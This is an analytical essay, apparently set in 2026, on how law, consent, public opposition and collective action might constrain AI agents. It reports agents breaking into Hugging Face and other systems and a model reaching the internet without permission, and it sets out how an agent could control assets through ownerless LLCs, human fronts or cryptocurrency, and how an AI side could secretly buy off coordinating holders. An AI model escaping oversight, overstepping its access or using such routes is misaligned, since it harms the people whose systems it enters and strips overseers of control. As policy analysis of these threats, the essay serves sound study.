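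*H. B. No. 469*, a bill in the Ohio General Assembly, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them personhood. According to BeInCrypto, the bill would also prevent an AI from serving as a company's officer, director or manager and from controlling property independently. If an AI broke the law, a human would have to bear the criminal liability.

Some sponsors mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software. Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, gives the example of a company that blames a car crash on the AI driving the car (as quoted in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026)). Air Canada lost that argument without any such law, so the bans may add little protection for customers.

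The bans keep an AI from building up wealth in its own name that would leave it better off if bargaining failed, but they also prevent people from offering it a payment it could enforce in court. A legislature can repeal its own laws, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it objects that these laws close the question permanently. Still, an AI offered a deal in Idaho today couldn't count on a repeal.

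### Companies and people as fronts

A ban on AI ownership doesn't stop an AI from controlling what a company owns. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how this might work without any person in charge. Someone sets up a limited liability company, writes into its operating agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then resigns as its only member. The company still exists, and it can own property and sign contracts.

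Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. A model law that many states have copied also dissolves a company after 90 days without members, though two companies that own each other might avoid this. Nobody appears to have used the method to free an AI from its owner.

It is simpler for the agent to use a human front, someone willing to register a company, open its bank account and sign what the agent sends. American banks generally have to identify whoever opens an account and, for a company, somebody who controls it. A front would pass these checks because the person is real and the documents are genuine. An agent can hold cryptocurrency without any identity check, since anyone who knows a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it.

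Relying on a human front also makes an agent vulnerable. The person could keep the money or talk to the police, and a court could order them to hand over the company's assets. Using twenty fronts makes an agent harder to shut out completely, but any of those twenty people might expose it.

### The EU's powers and how it has used them

The European Union has the most direct legal power over AI models sold in its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office's powers escalate. The office can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed. It can then require the developer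 to reduce a serious risk. *Article 93* of the Act (European Commission) also allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For refusing information or access, the limit is 1% or €7.5 million. OpenAI's revenue is currently running at roughly $50 billion a year, so a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, less than its reported operating loss for an average two weeks of the third quarter. Losing the European market would probably be a more serious threat to a company that needs to show investors growth.

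So far the Commission appears only to have asked questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August. One set covered safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale, and another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe.

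The Commission is weakest at detection. Developers have to report serious incidents, but the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls on the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing use and test results, and to make full use of the Commission's powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

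Checking would take more people. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A case under an earlier law on online platforms suggests how long enforcement might take. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

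Removing a model from the market also wouldn't necessarily stop it running. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in their developer's own tests, not serving European customers. The power to remove works better against a product such as an app, because the company selling it needs app stores and a hidden agent doesn't. On 2 December, when an EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent took effect, the Commission asked Apple and Google how they were keeping such apps out of their stores, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

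### American state laws and the White House accord

New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours of identifying them, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured. The main difference between the two laws, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), is that Illinois requires an outside audit every year, while New York required only one, when a developer became large enough for the law to apply.

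The reporting deadline would shorten delays like the four weeks OpenAI stayed silent after it discovered the Medicare break-in, but not the weeks before that, when OpenAI didn't know about it. The fines in New York's law, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are also small for companies of this size, since Anthropic took in $3 million roughly every 23 minutes in the third quarter.

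A New York law signed in October goes further to protect children by letting the state's attorney general sue over harmful companion chatbots. Penalties can include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. At least one state is therefore willing to authorize the shutdown of an AI product, though this law covers consumer chatbots and not agents that escape control.

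The federal government has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

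The accord and the Illinois law both involve outside auditors, but a company that found an audit embarrassing or expensive could leave the accord and lose only some reputation. To escape the law, it would have to give up its business in Illinois. Lawmakers quoted by WTOP News estimate that Illinois, New York and California, which has a similar law, make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer would find it hard to abandon all three.

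### Why law can matter even when an agent can break it

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though breaking into other people's computers was already illegal. An agent that expects to evade the police, or has nothing they could take from it, has no selfish reason to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein accept that this is true of an AI that already expects to be deleted and of one that could defeat people while losing almost nothing.

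They reply that laws also affect how people act, partly by letting them predict what others will do. Suppose an agent has stolen money and holds it in accounts at ten banks. Freezing the accounts works only if all ten banks do it, because otherwise the agent moves its money to one that hasn't. Freezing costs each bank 1 unit in lost business and is worth 4 units to it if all ten act. A bank therefore expects to gain by freezing only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other nine will all freeze too. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to be about 86% sure of each one.

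Without a law, a bank might well be less sure than that. A public order to all ten banks could give it enough confidence to act even if it didn't fear a fine. Salib and Goldstein rely on the same effect when they argue that property rights would help people and AI systems expect peace from each other.

Some legal scholars would expect people to cooperate without a law. Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in close-knit communities often settle disputes through custom and reputation. Salib and Goldstein answer that this works among people who deal with each other repeatedly, but an economy full of AI agents would be huge and mostly anonymous. They also doubt that judges would enforce an AI's contract against written law, even if they saw that doing so would reduce conflict.

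The coordination argument is convincing as long as an agent depends on people who follow the law. A legal order makes banks, server hosts and repair companies less willing to deal with the agent, even though it doesn't give the agent a reason to obey. If one of the ten banks in the example were abroad and ignored the order, the freeze would fail even if the other nine obeyed.

### What is weakening legal authority

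The best evidence that legal authority over AI agents is eroding is that agents can act much faster than regulators respond. OpenAI's agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, and the Commission sent its specific questions about such incidents almost 17 weeks after that attack began. Courts can issue emergency orders much faster, but they need to know whom to address. Automatic measures could take effect in time, such as a bank's rule that freezes an account after suspicious transfers, but that rule would also freeze some innocent customers' money.

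There is good evidence that national borders also limit legal authority over AI agents. Australian officials learned of the Medicare break-in from an American company that had waited weeks to tell them. According to Uuk, Virkkunen has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. Governments can still put pressure on a foreign developer that wants to sell to their citizens or has assets in their country, but they have much less influence over an agent that seeks neither customers nor assets there.

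Companies try to shape the rules, but the evidence that they control them is mixed. TechNet, an industry group, objected to Illinois's annual audits and lost, while Anthropic supported the bill. In the EU, lawmakers postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Such delays suit many companies, but the Commission's proposal tied the postponement to unfinished technical standards, so lobbying may not have been the main cause. Trump has also warned states not to regulate AI. If Congress or the courts overturned the state laws, American developers would face little besides the voluntary accord.

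Automated policing and administration could weaken legal authority most, but so far there is the least evidence that they do. Today a judge's order passes through clerks, bank staff and police officers, any of whom might notice that something is wrong. If agents did all this work, a misaligned system could lose or change an order, and few people would be able to notice. Britain's Post Office scandal shows how officials can come to trust a system too much. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because faulty accounting software showed money missing. Many of them took over twenty years to clear their names, even though the software had no aims of its own.

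## Legitimacy and human consent

Courts and police can force only a small fraction of people to obey at any one time. A legal system works mainly because most people comply without force, some from habit or self-interest and some because they think the government is legitimate. If they stopped complying, whoever was in charge would need far more police, and the police would have to keep obeying too.

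### How consent becomes power

Around 1550 the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked how one tyrant, with two eyes and two hands, could rule millions. He answered that the subjects lend the tyrant their own eyes and hands when they spy, guard and collect taxes for him. If they stopped serving, he would fall without anyone fighting him. La Boétie wrote that they keep serving because half a dozen favourites profit from the tyranny, several hundred people profit under the favourites, and thousands more under those several hundred.

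The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar point in 1741. The governed always outnumber their rulers, so rulers depend on opinion. A despot might drive ordinary subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his own guards by keeping their good opinion.

Suppose a country has 10 million people and one guard can force 20 of them to obey. Ruling by force alone takes 500,000 guards. If 99% of people obey willingly, 5,000 guards are enough to control the rest. If automated surveillance let one guard control 2,000 people, 5,000 guards could rule the country even if nobody consented.

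The sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority: tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader, and belief in properly made laws. He noticed that a ruler whose subjects are helpless may not bother to justify himself to them, but still needs the loyalty of his staff. The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned these ideas into practical advice in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), which lists 198 methods of protest and non-cooperation, including strikes, boycotts and deliberate slowness by officials.

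Sharp's theory works only if the ruler needs the people who refuse to cooperate. The peace researcher Johan Galtung pointed out that a government that wants a people's land but not their work loses little when they stop working. Such people need allies among those the government does depend on.

### What nonviolent campaigns have achieved

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to topple a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its goal within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By that standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

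Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference largely to the number of participants. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active participants and the average violent one about 50,000. A large crowd is more likely to include friends and relatives of the soldiers facing it, which makes the soldiers less willing to shoot. East Germany's secret police had roughly 90,000 staff and 180,000 informers in 1989, or about one for every 60 people. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

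The comparison can't fully separate the effect of nonviolence from the circumstances in which people choose it. People may protest peacefully where a government is already weak, and they may join campaigns they expect to win. Other researchers have objected that many campaigns classified as nonviolent involved riots.

Chenoweth's best-known finding is that no campaign in the data failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. In 2020 Chenoweth published a correction naming two campaigns that passed the threshold and failed, one in Brunei in 1962 and one in Bahrain from 2011. Few campaigns get that big, and most successful campaigns won with fewer people. A campaign may also reach 3.5% because it is already winning.

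Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful too. Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded. They were smaller on average and relied more on marches than on strikes, and governments had become better at countering them. The 3.5% figure also comes entirely from conflicts in which rulers needed human soldiers and officials, so it is no evidence that the same share of people could stop an AI side whose guards and clerks were machines.

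### When AI agents would need consent

AI agents that don't value human consent in itself need it only while they depend on people to act or to refrain from interfering. They might need people to comply with their decisions. For example, an agent that sets rents relies on tenants to pay, unless it can also lock them out. They might also need people to staff institutions, and staff who think an organisation is legitimate need less supervision than staff who want to resist it. Strikes are effective because employers depend on workers in the same way, and this dependence shrinks as machines take over the work.

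Even an AI side that employed nobody would need people not to sabotage its power lines and cables, which are too long to guard easily. Majority support wouldn't prevent sabotage. In a country of 100 million, if one person in 100,000 were willing to cause damage, there would be 1,000 saboteurs. Concessions might not help either, because no one could promise that all 1,000 would stop. The AI side might do better to spend the money on guards and repairs instead of making concessions, especially once machines could do both jobs.

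People would have a stronger bargaining position if an AI cared about consent for its own sake. Suppose an AI side could take 90 of 100 by force, leaving people with nothing. Under the even split of the surplus described earlier, people would get 5. If the AI side valued anything it took without consent at only half as much, its fallback would be worth 45 and people would get 27.5, although they would be no stronger than before. Automation wouldn't reduce this leverage, but people would have it only if developers succeeded in giving the AI that value and it lasted.

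How the AI treated people would depend partly on what it counted as consent. If it valued recorded approval, such as votes or signatures, it would have a reason to manipulate people into approving. If it valued only free and informed agreement, it would have a reason not to deceive them, but developers would have to define "free and informed" well enough to train it, and people disagree about that even when no AI is involved.

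### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Governments could lose their need for consent before any AI system took power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people partly because they need people's taxes, work and military service. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Autocrats also need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or let a revolt succeed.

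AI could weaken each of these ties. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on ordinary people. If a third of them refuse to pay, the government loses about 27, so it would rather make a concession that costs 10. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and ordinary people pay only 15, the same refusal costs the government 5, which is less than the concession, so it can ignore the refusal. Elections could continue, but politicians would lose less by ignoring or restricting them.

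Taxing AI and sharing the money would help people who lost their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also give the state economic leverage over them. Someone who lives on government payments has more to fear from offending the government than someone who pays it taxes.

Voting can protect people who contribute little to the state's income. In most rich democracies, pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet governments spend heavily on them, in part because so many of them vote. But working-age officials, judges and police run the institutions under which pensioners vote, and many other voters expect to need a pension themselves. It is hard to know whether elections would protect people as well if nearly everyone depended on the state and machines did the officials' work.

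### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get much of their income from oil instead of taxes on their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces.

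Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil producers differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. They followed countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as it came to depend on oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. They found that oil did hinder democracy in the decades that followed.

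If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who receives the money. Oil often belongs to the state, but private companies own the leading AI systems. A government would therefore have to collect large taxes from those companies before it could do without its citizens' taxes. Until then, the companies might gain more influence over the government than the government gains over its citizens.

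Oil seems to do more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is. This is somewhat reassuring for countries that already have strong courts and elections, but none of them has been in a position where it needed neither workers nor taxes.

In another way, the comparison with oil states understates the danger, because their rulers still need people to pump the oil and guard the palace. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money and a large army, but oil workers went on strike in late 1978. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would not have had either problem.

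### Surveillance and automated force

The forum post *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* argues that surveillance used to be limited by how much information officers and informers could process. It cites a 2019 Carnegie Endowment index that lists at least 75 of 176 countries as using AI for surveillance, including 64 with facial recognition. These figures are old, and they show only that governments had the tools, not that the tools kept anyone in power.

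Better evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues matched records of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest, and the purchases reduced later protests. Other changes that local officials made at the same time are difficult to rule out completely, but the study measures an effect on protest rather than just counting cameras.

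Predicting what people will do has been harder than identifying them. In 2023 The Markup, a news organisation, checked 23,631 predictions that a commercial program had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime reported later. Newer systems may do much better, and a government that wants to frighten protesters may not care much about accurate predictions. It can arrest people it has identified at one march to discourage others from joining the next.

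Armed forces would be harder to automate than camera surveillance. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* concedes that autonomous weapons would still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. But a ruler could replace most of the people who might refuse to fire on a crowd long before he could replace the mechanics who maintain the weapons.

AI systems might refuse such orders themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values the company tries to give its models, notes that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed many others to help them. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse such help, as a soldier or an official might. If every copy of a model refused, the ruler would lose a whole workforce at once. But a government that controlled the model could retrain it so that every copy obeyed, whereas it would have to win over human soldiers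 separately. It could also use another model.

### Whether AI can talk people into consenting

A ruler who needs people's consent may try to produce it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a neutral chat about something else.

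| Persuader | Average increase in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

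The AI seems to have won mainly by giving people more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and answered almost instantly. When limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, so false claims could also persuade people.

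In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A temporary change of mind is enough to win a vote held the next day, but getting people to accept an authority for years would probably take repeated persuasion, which an assistant they consult every day would have many opportunities to attempt.

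Participants had also agreed to take part in a conversation, whereas many people would ignore a message from a stranger. If rival campaigns used equally good AI, some of their effects might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the models could still tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### How opposition to data centres became a constraint

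Americans were uneasy about AI well before they had much chance to vote on it. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% were more concerned than excited about its growing use, while 10% were more excited than concerned. These opinions constrain AI only when someone with authority acts on them. Data centres gave people a way to press for such action, because developers need permission from local governments to build them.

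Public opinion on data centres changed quickly. According to Random Length News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), 75% of Americans said in an August 2026 poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research that they would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas the public had been about evenly split a year earlier. In an NBC exit poll cited in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

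On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Citizens had started more than half of the measures, and one group estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 (Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026)). If that estimate is roughly right, the extra spending did little to win consent. But many of the measures were narrower than a ban. Some applied only to data centres above 25 MW, and others lasted only 180 days.

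Several organisations count the projects that local opposition has stopped. The figures below come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), Random Length News, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
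| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap Pro's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so the exact sums are unreliable. Heatmap Pro thinks its own figure is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Other counts may be too high. Exponent (2025) reviewed an earlier Data Center Watch report and found that local groups hadn't opposed several of the large projects the report listed as blocked. In those cases, the company had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby.

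Cancellation also usually comes before anything is built (Uptime Institute, 2026), so it takes no existing computers away from AI companies. It may even help the owners of existing sites, who would face less new competition and could perhaps charge higher rents, according to National Law Review. Residents can also fail to stop a project. In Saline, Michigan, they voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later (Fortune, 2026).

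Opposition has nevertheless spread beyond individual projects. More than 300 American cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or temporary halts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). New York paused state permits for data centres of 50 MW or more in July, and Texas paused new grid connections in August. Officials in Seoul announced that new data centres would need the consent of most residents within 200 metres, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*.

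Most of these opponents object to electricity bills, water use and noise, not to what AI agents do. Developers can therefore win some consent by paying for grid upgrades or choosing better sites. In a Politico poll cited by Uptime Institute, support for a new local data centre would halve if it added $10 to monthly energy bills, so a developer that covered the cost might keep much of that support. People who feared the agents themselves would be harder to win over this way, but they couldn't rely on a town council to refuse a permit, because a company doesn't need one to run a new agent in an existing data centre.

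## Why humans may fail to use leverage they hold in common

Towns, workers, investors, chipmakers and governments each hold some leverage over AI, but none holds enough to bargain for everyone. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people with a shared interest often fail to act on it. When a group wins something that benefits all its members, those who did nothing benefit too, and one person's effort rarely decides the result. This creates a collective action problem, in which each member does better by leaving the effort to others even though the group would gain if all acted. Olson expected small groups to manage better because each member gets a larger share of the gain and the others notice who isn't helping. Large groups usually need what he called selective incentives, which reward members who help or penalise those who don't.

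By this reasoning, a few AI companies or two governments should find it easier to act together than billions of consumers. But the small groups also tend to gain the most from AI. Chipmakers could greatly slow AI systems, but they would lose the most sales by doing so. The American government could stop much of the world's AI computing but worries about losing its lead over China. Even among ordinary people, a worker whose job an agent is about to take has more reason to resist than a shopper who gets cheaper goods from the same agent.

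Further training is one of the things people could withhold together. Slowing it wouldn't affect agents already running, but AI systems would depend on people for longer, so people would lose their leverage more slowly.

### A threshold game

Suppose ten holders control something an AI side needs. If at least eight withhold it, the AI side gives way and all ten gain 10, including any who kept supplying it. Withholding costs a holder 3 whether or not the effort succeeds. Each holder's payoff depends on what the other nine do:

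| Other holders who withhold | Payoff from withholding | Payoff from not withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | −3 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 10 |

It is stable for nobody to withhold, because a holder that starts alone loses 3. It is also stable for exactly eight to withhold. Each of the eight gets 7 and would get nothing if it stopped, because only seven would be left. The other two get 10 and have no reason to join. With any other number, at least one holder would do better by switching.

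The AI side can break up the group of eight by offering one member just over 7 to keep supplying it. This ends an arrangement that was worth 10 to each of the ten holders, which is 100 in total, or 76 after subtracting the costs of withholding.

If a rule binds all ten members to withhold, the AI side has to buy three of them to break the arrangement. The rule needs a penalty, since any one member could otherwise stop withholding, save 3 and still enjoy the result. A penalty of 4 is enough. If the three members know that the AI side is buying all of them, each will want more than 11, to cover the 7 it would lose and the penalty of 4, so the AI side pays more than 33 in total. But if the AI side approaches each one secretly, each believes that the other nine will keep withholding. Each then expects to end up with 10 − 4 = 6 by stopping, instead of 7, so it sells for just over 1, and the AI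 side breaks the arrangement for little more than 3. If secret deals can't be detected, ten members bound by a rule may therefore be easier to buy off than eight who all know they are needed.

Holders who decide separately may never withhold in sufficient numbers. Withholding is worthwhile for a holder only if they think there is more than a 30% chance that exactly seven others will do it. If each of the others has the same independent chance of withholding, that chance has to be between about 75% and 80% for withholding to be worthwhile. Below that range the effort will probably fail, and above it the effort will probably succeed without the holder.

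Withholding also costs some real holders more than others. Suppose three of the ten would each lose 12 by withholding, perhaps because they sell chips to AI companies. They won't join for a gain of 10, so the group stays at seven. Side payments can break an arrangement, but here they could help build one. The others could pay one of the three slightly more than 2 to become the eighth member, and everyone would still gain.

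### Companies that slowed down alone

The clearest failure to use shared leverage in 2026 came in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company was behaving like a holder of shared leverage who expects too few others to join in using it.

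Later in the year, though, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some work unilaterally. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into outside systems, paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got onto the internet without permission. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders write that this had "a real competitive cost" and complain that they didn't know whether other companies were following comparable standards.

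These pauses are only weak evidence of cooperation. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and official investigations, so it has its own reasons to stop. In the game, a holder whose private benefit from withholding is more than 3 will withhold whatever the others do.

Anthropic's latest delay is harder to explain this way. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off its next model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Smaller-scale research has continued, which will make up for some of the lost time, according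 to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

OpenAI paused in September, but its competitors don't seem to have waited. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's announcement, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. Releases aren't evidence of what a company is training, but OpenAI's rivals clearly kept competing for customers.

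Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original starting date or will see the new one. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Still, a rival can't safely make its own pause depend on one it can't see.

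Amodei (2026) thinks good practices can spread without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because a more responsible company gets better staff. But Amodei admits that the method works best for a company in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore has to race, which leads others to race too. Recruitment probably helps to spread practices that require little sacrifice, but the incentive would have to be very strong to make up for months of lost progress.

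### Asking governments to set the pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge is useful in a threshold game, where people need to know that others would join. But signing a letter requires much less sacrifice than pausing, so it shows less about what the signatories would give up.

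On 12 September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Trump dismissed the idea and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Two weeks later, companies signed the voluntary White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. These commitments don't slow anyone down, though cooperating on checking models could make a slowdown easier to agree on later.

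Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a company would keep racing even if it knew all the others would slow down. In the threshold game, a company slows down if it knows its slowdown is needed. The executives' statements fit the threshold game better, but a company that intended to keep racing would have reason to say the same things. A law binding all the companies would work in either game.

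Amodei now wants such a law. He argues that a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In the game, that would mean a threshold of ten instead of eight, so any one holder could ruin the effort. He proposes that frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and that regulators be able to block training. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, without saying who would enforce them.

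Companies that ask for restraints on themselves resemble the union members Olson described. He wrote that over 90% would not attend meetings, yet over 90% would vote to make everyone join and pay dues. People who won't take on a burden alone may be glad to share it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has a less generous explanation. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which answers part of the objection, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face the costs.

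By early December Congress had not passed any such law. The Democrats won both houses in November and have promised more oversight of AI, but even they have trouble acting together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. The government can intervene when it wants to. Earlier in the year, according to Fortune (2026), export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

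In late September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would count, or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology consultant interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks current relations may not allow much more than these limited results.

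Before a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two countries would also share ways of testing advanced models, according to *Trump's Treasury Secretary* in Mint. None of these plans commits either country to slowing down. But if both governments learned of a serious incident at the same time, they would at least have a common reason to act.

### Who can bargain for humanity

Even if people agreed on what they wanted from an AI, someone would have to negotiate for them. Suppose a misaligned AI offers to stop sabotaging safety research in return for a small share of the future's resources. Humanity might gain by accepting, but it has no representative who could sign the deal. Future generations don't exist yet, and people alive today have no agreed way to commit resources that far ahead. Many would also think the danger too small to justify giving up any resources.

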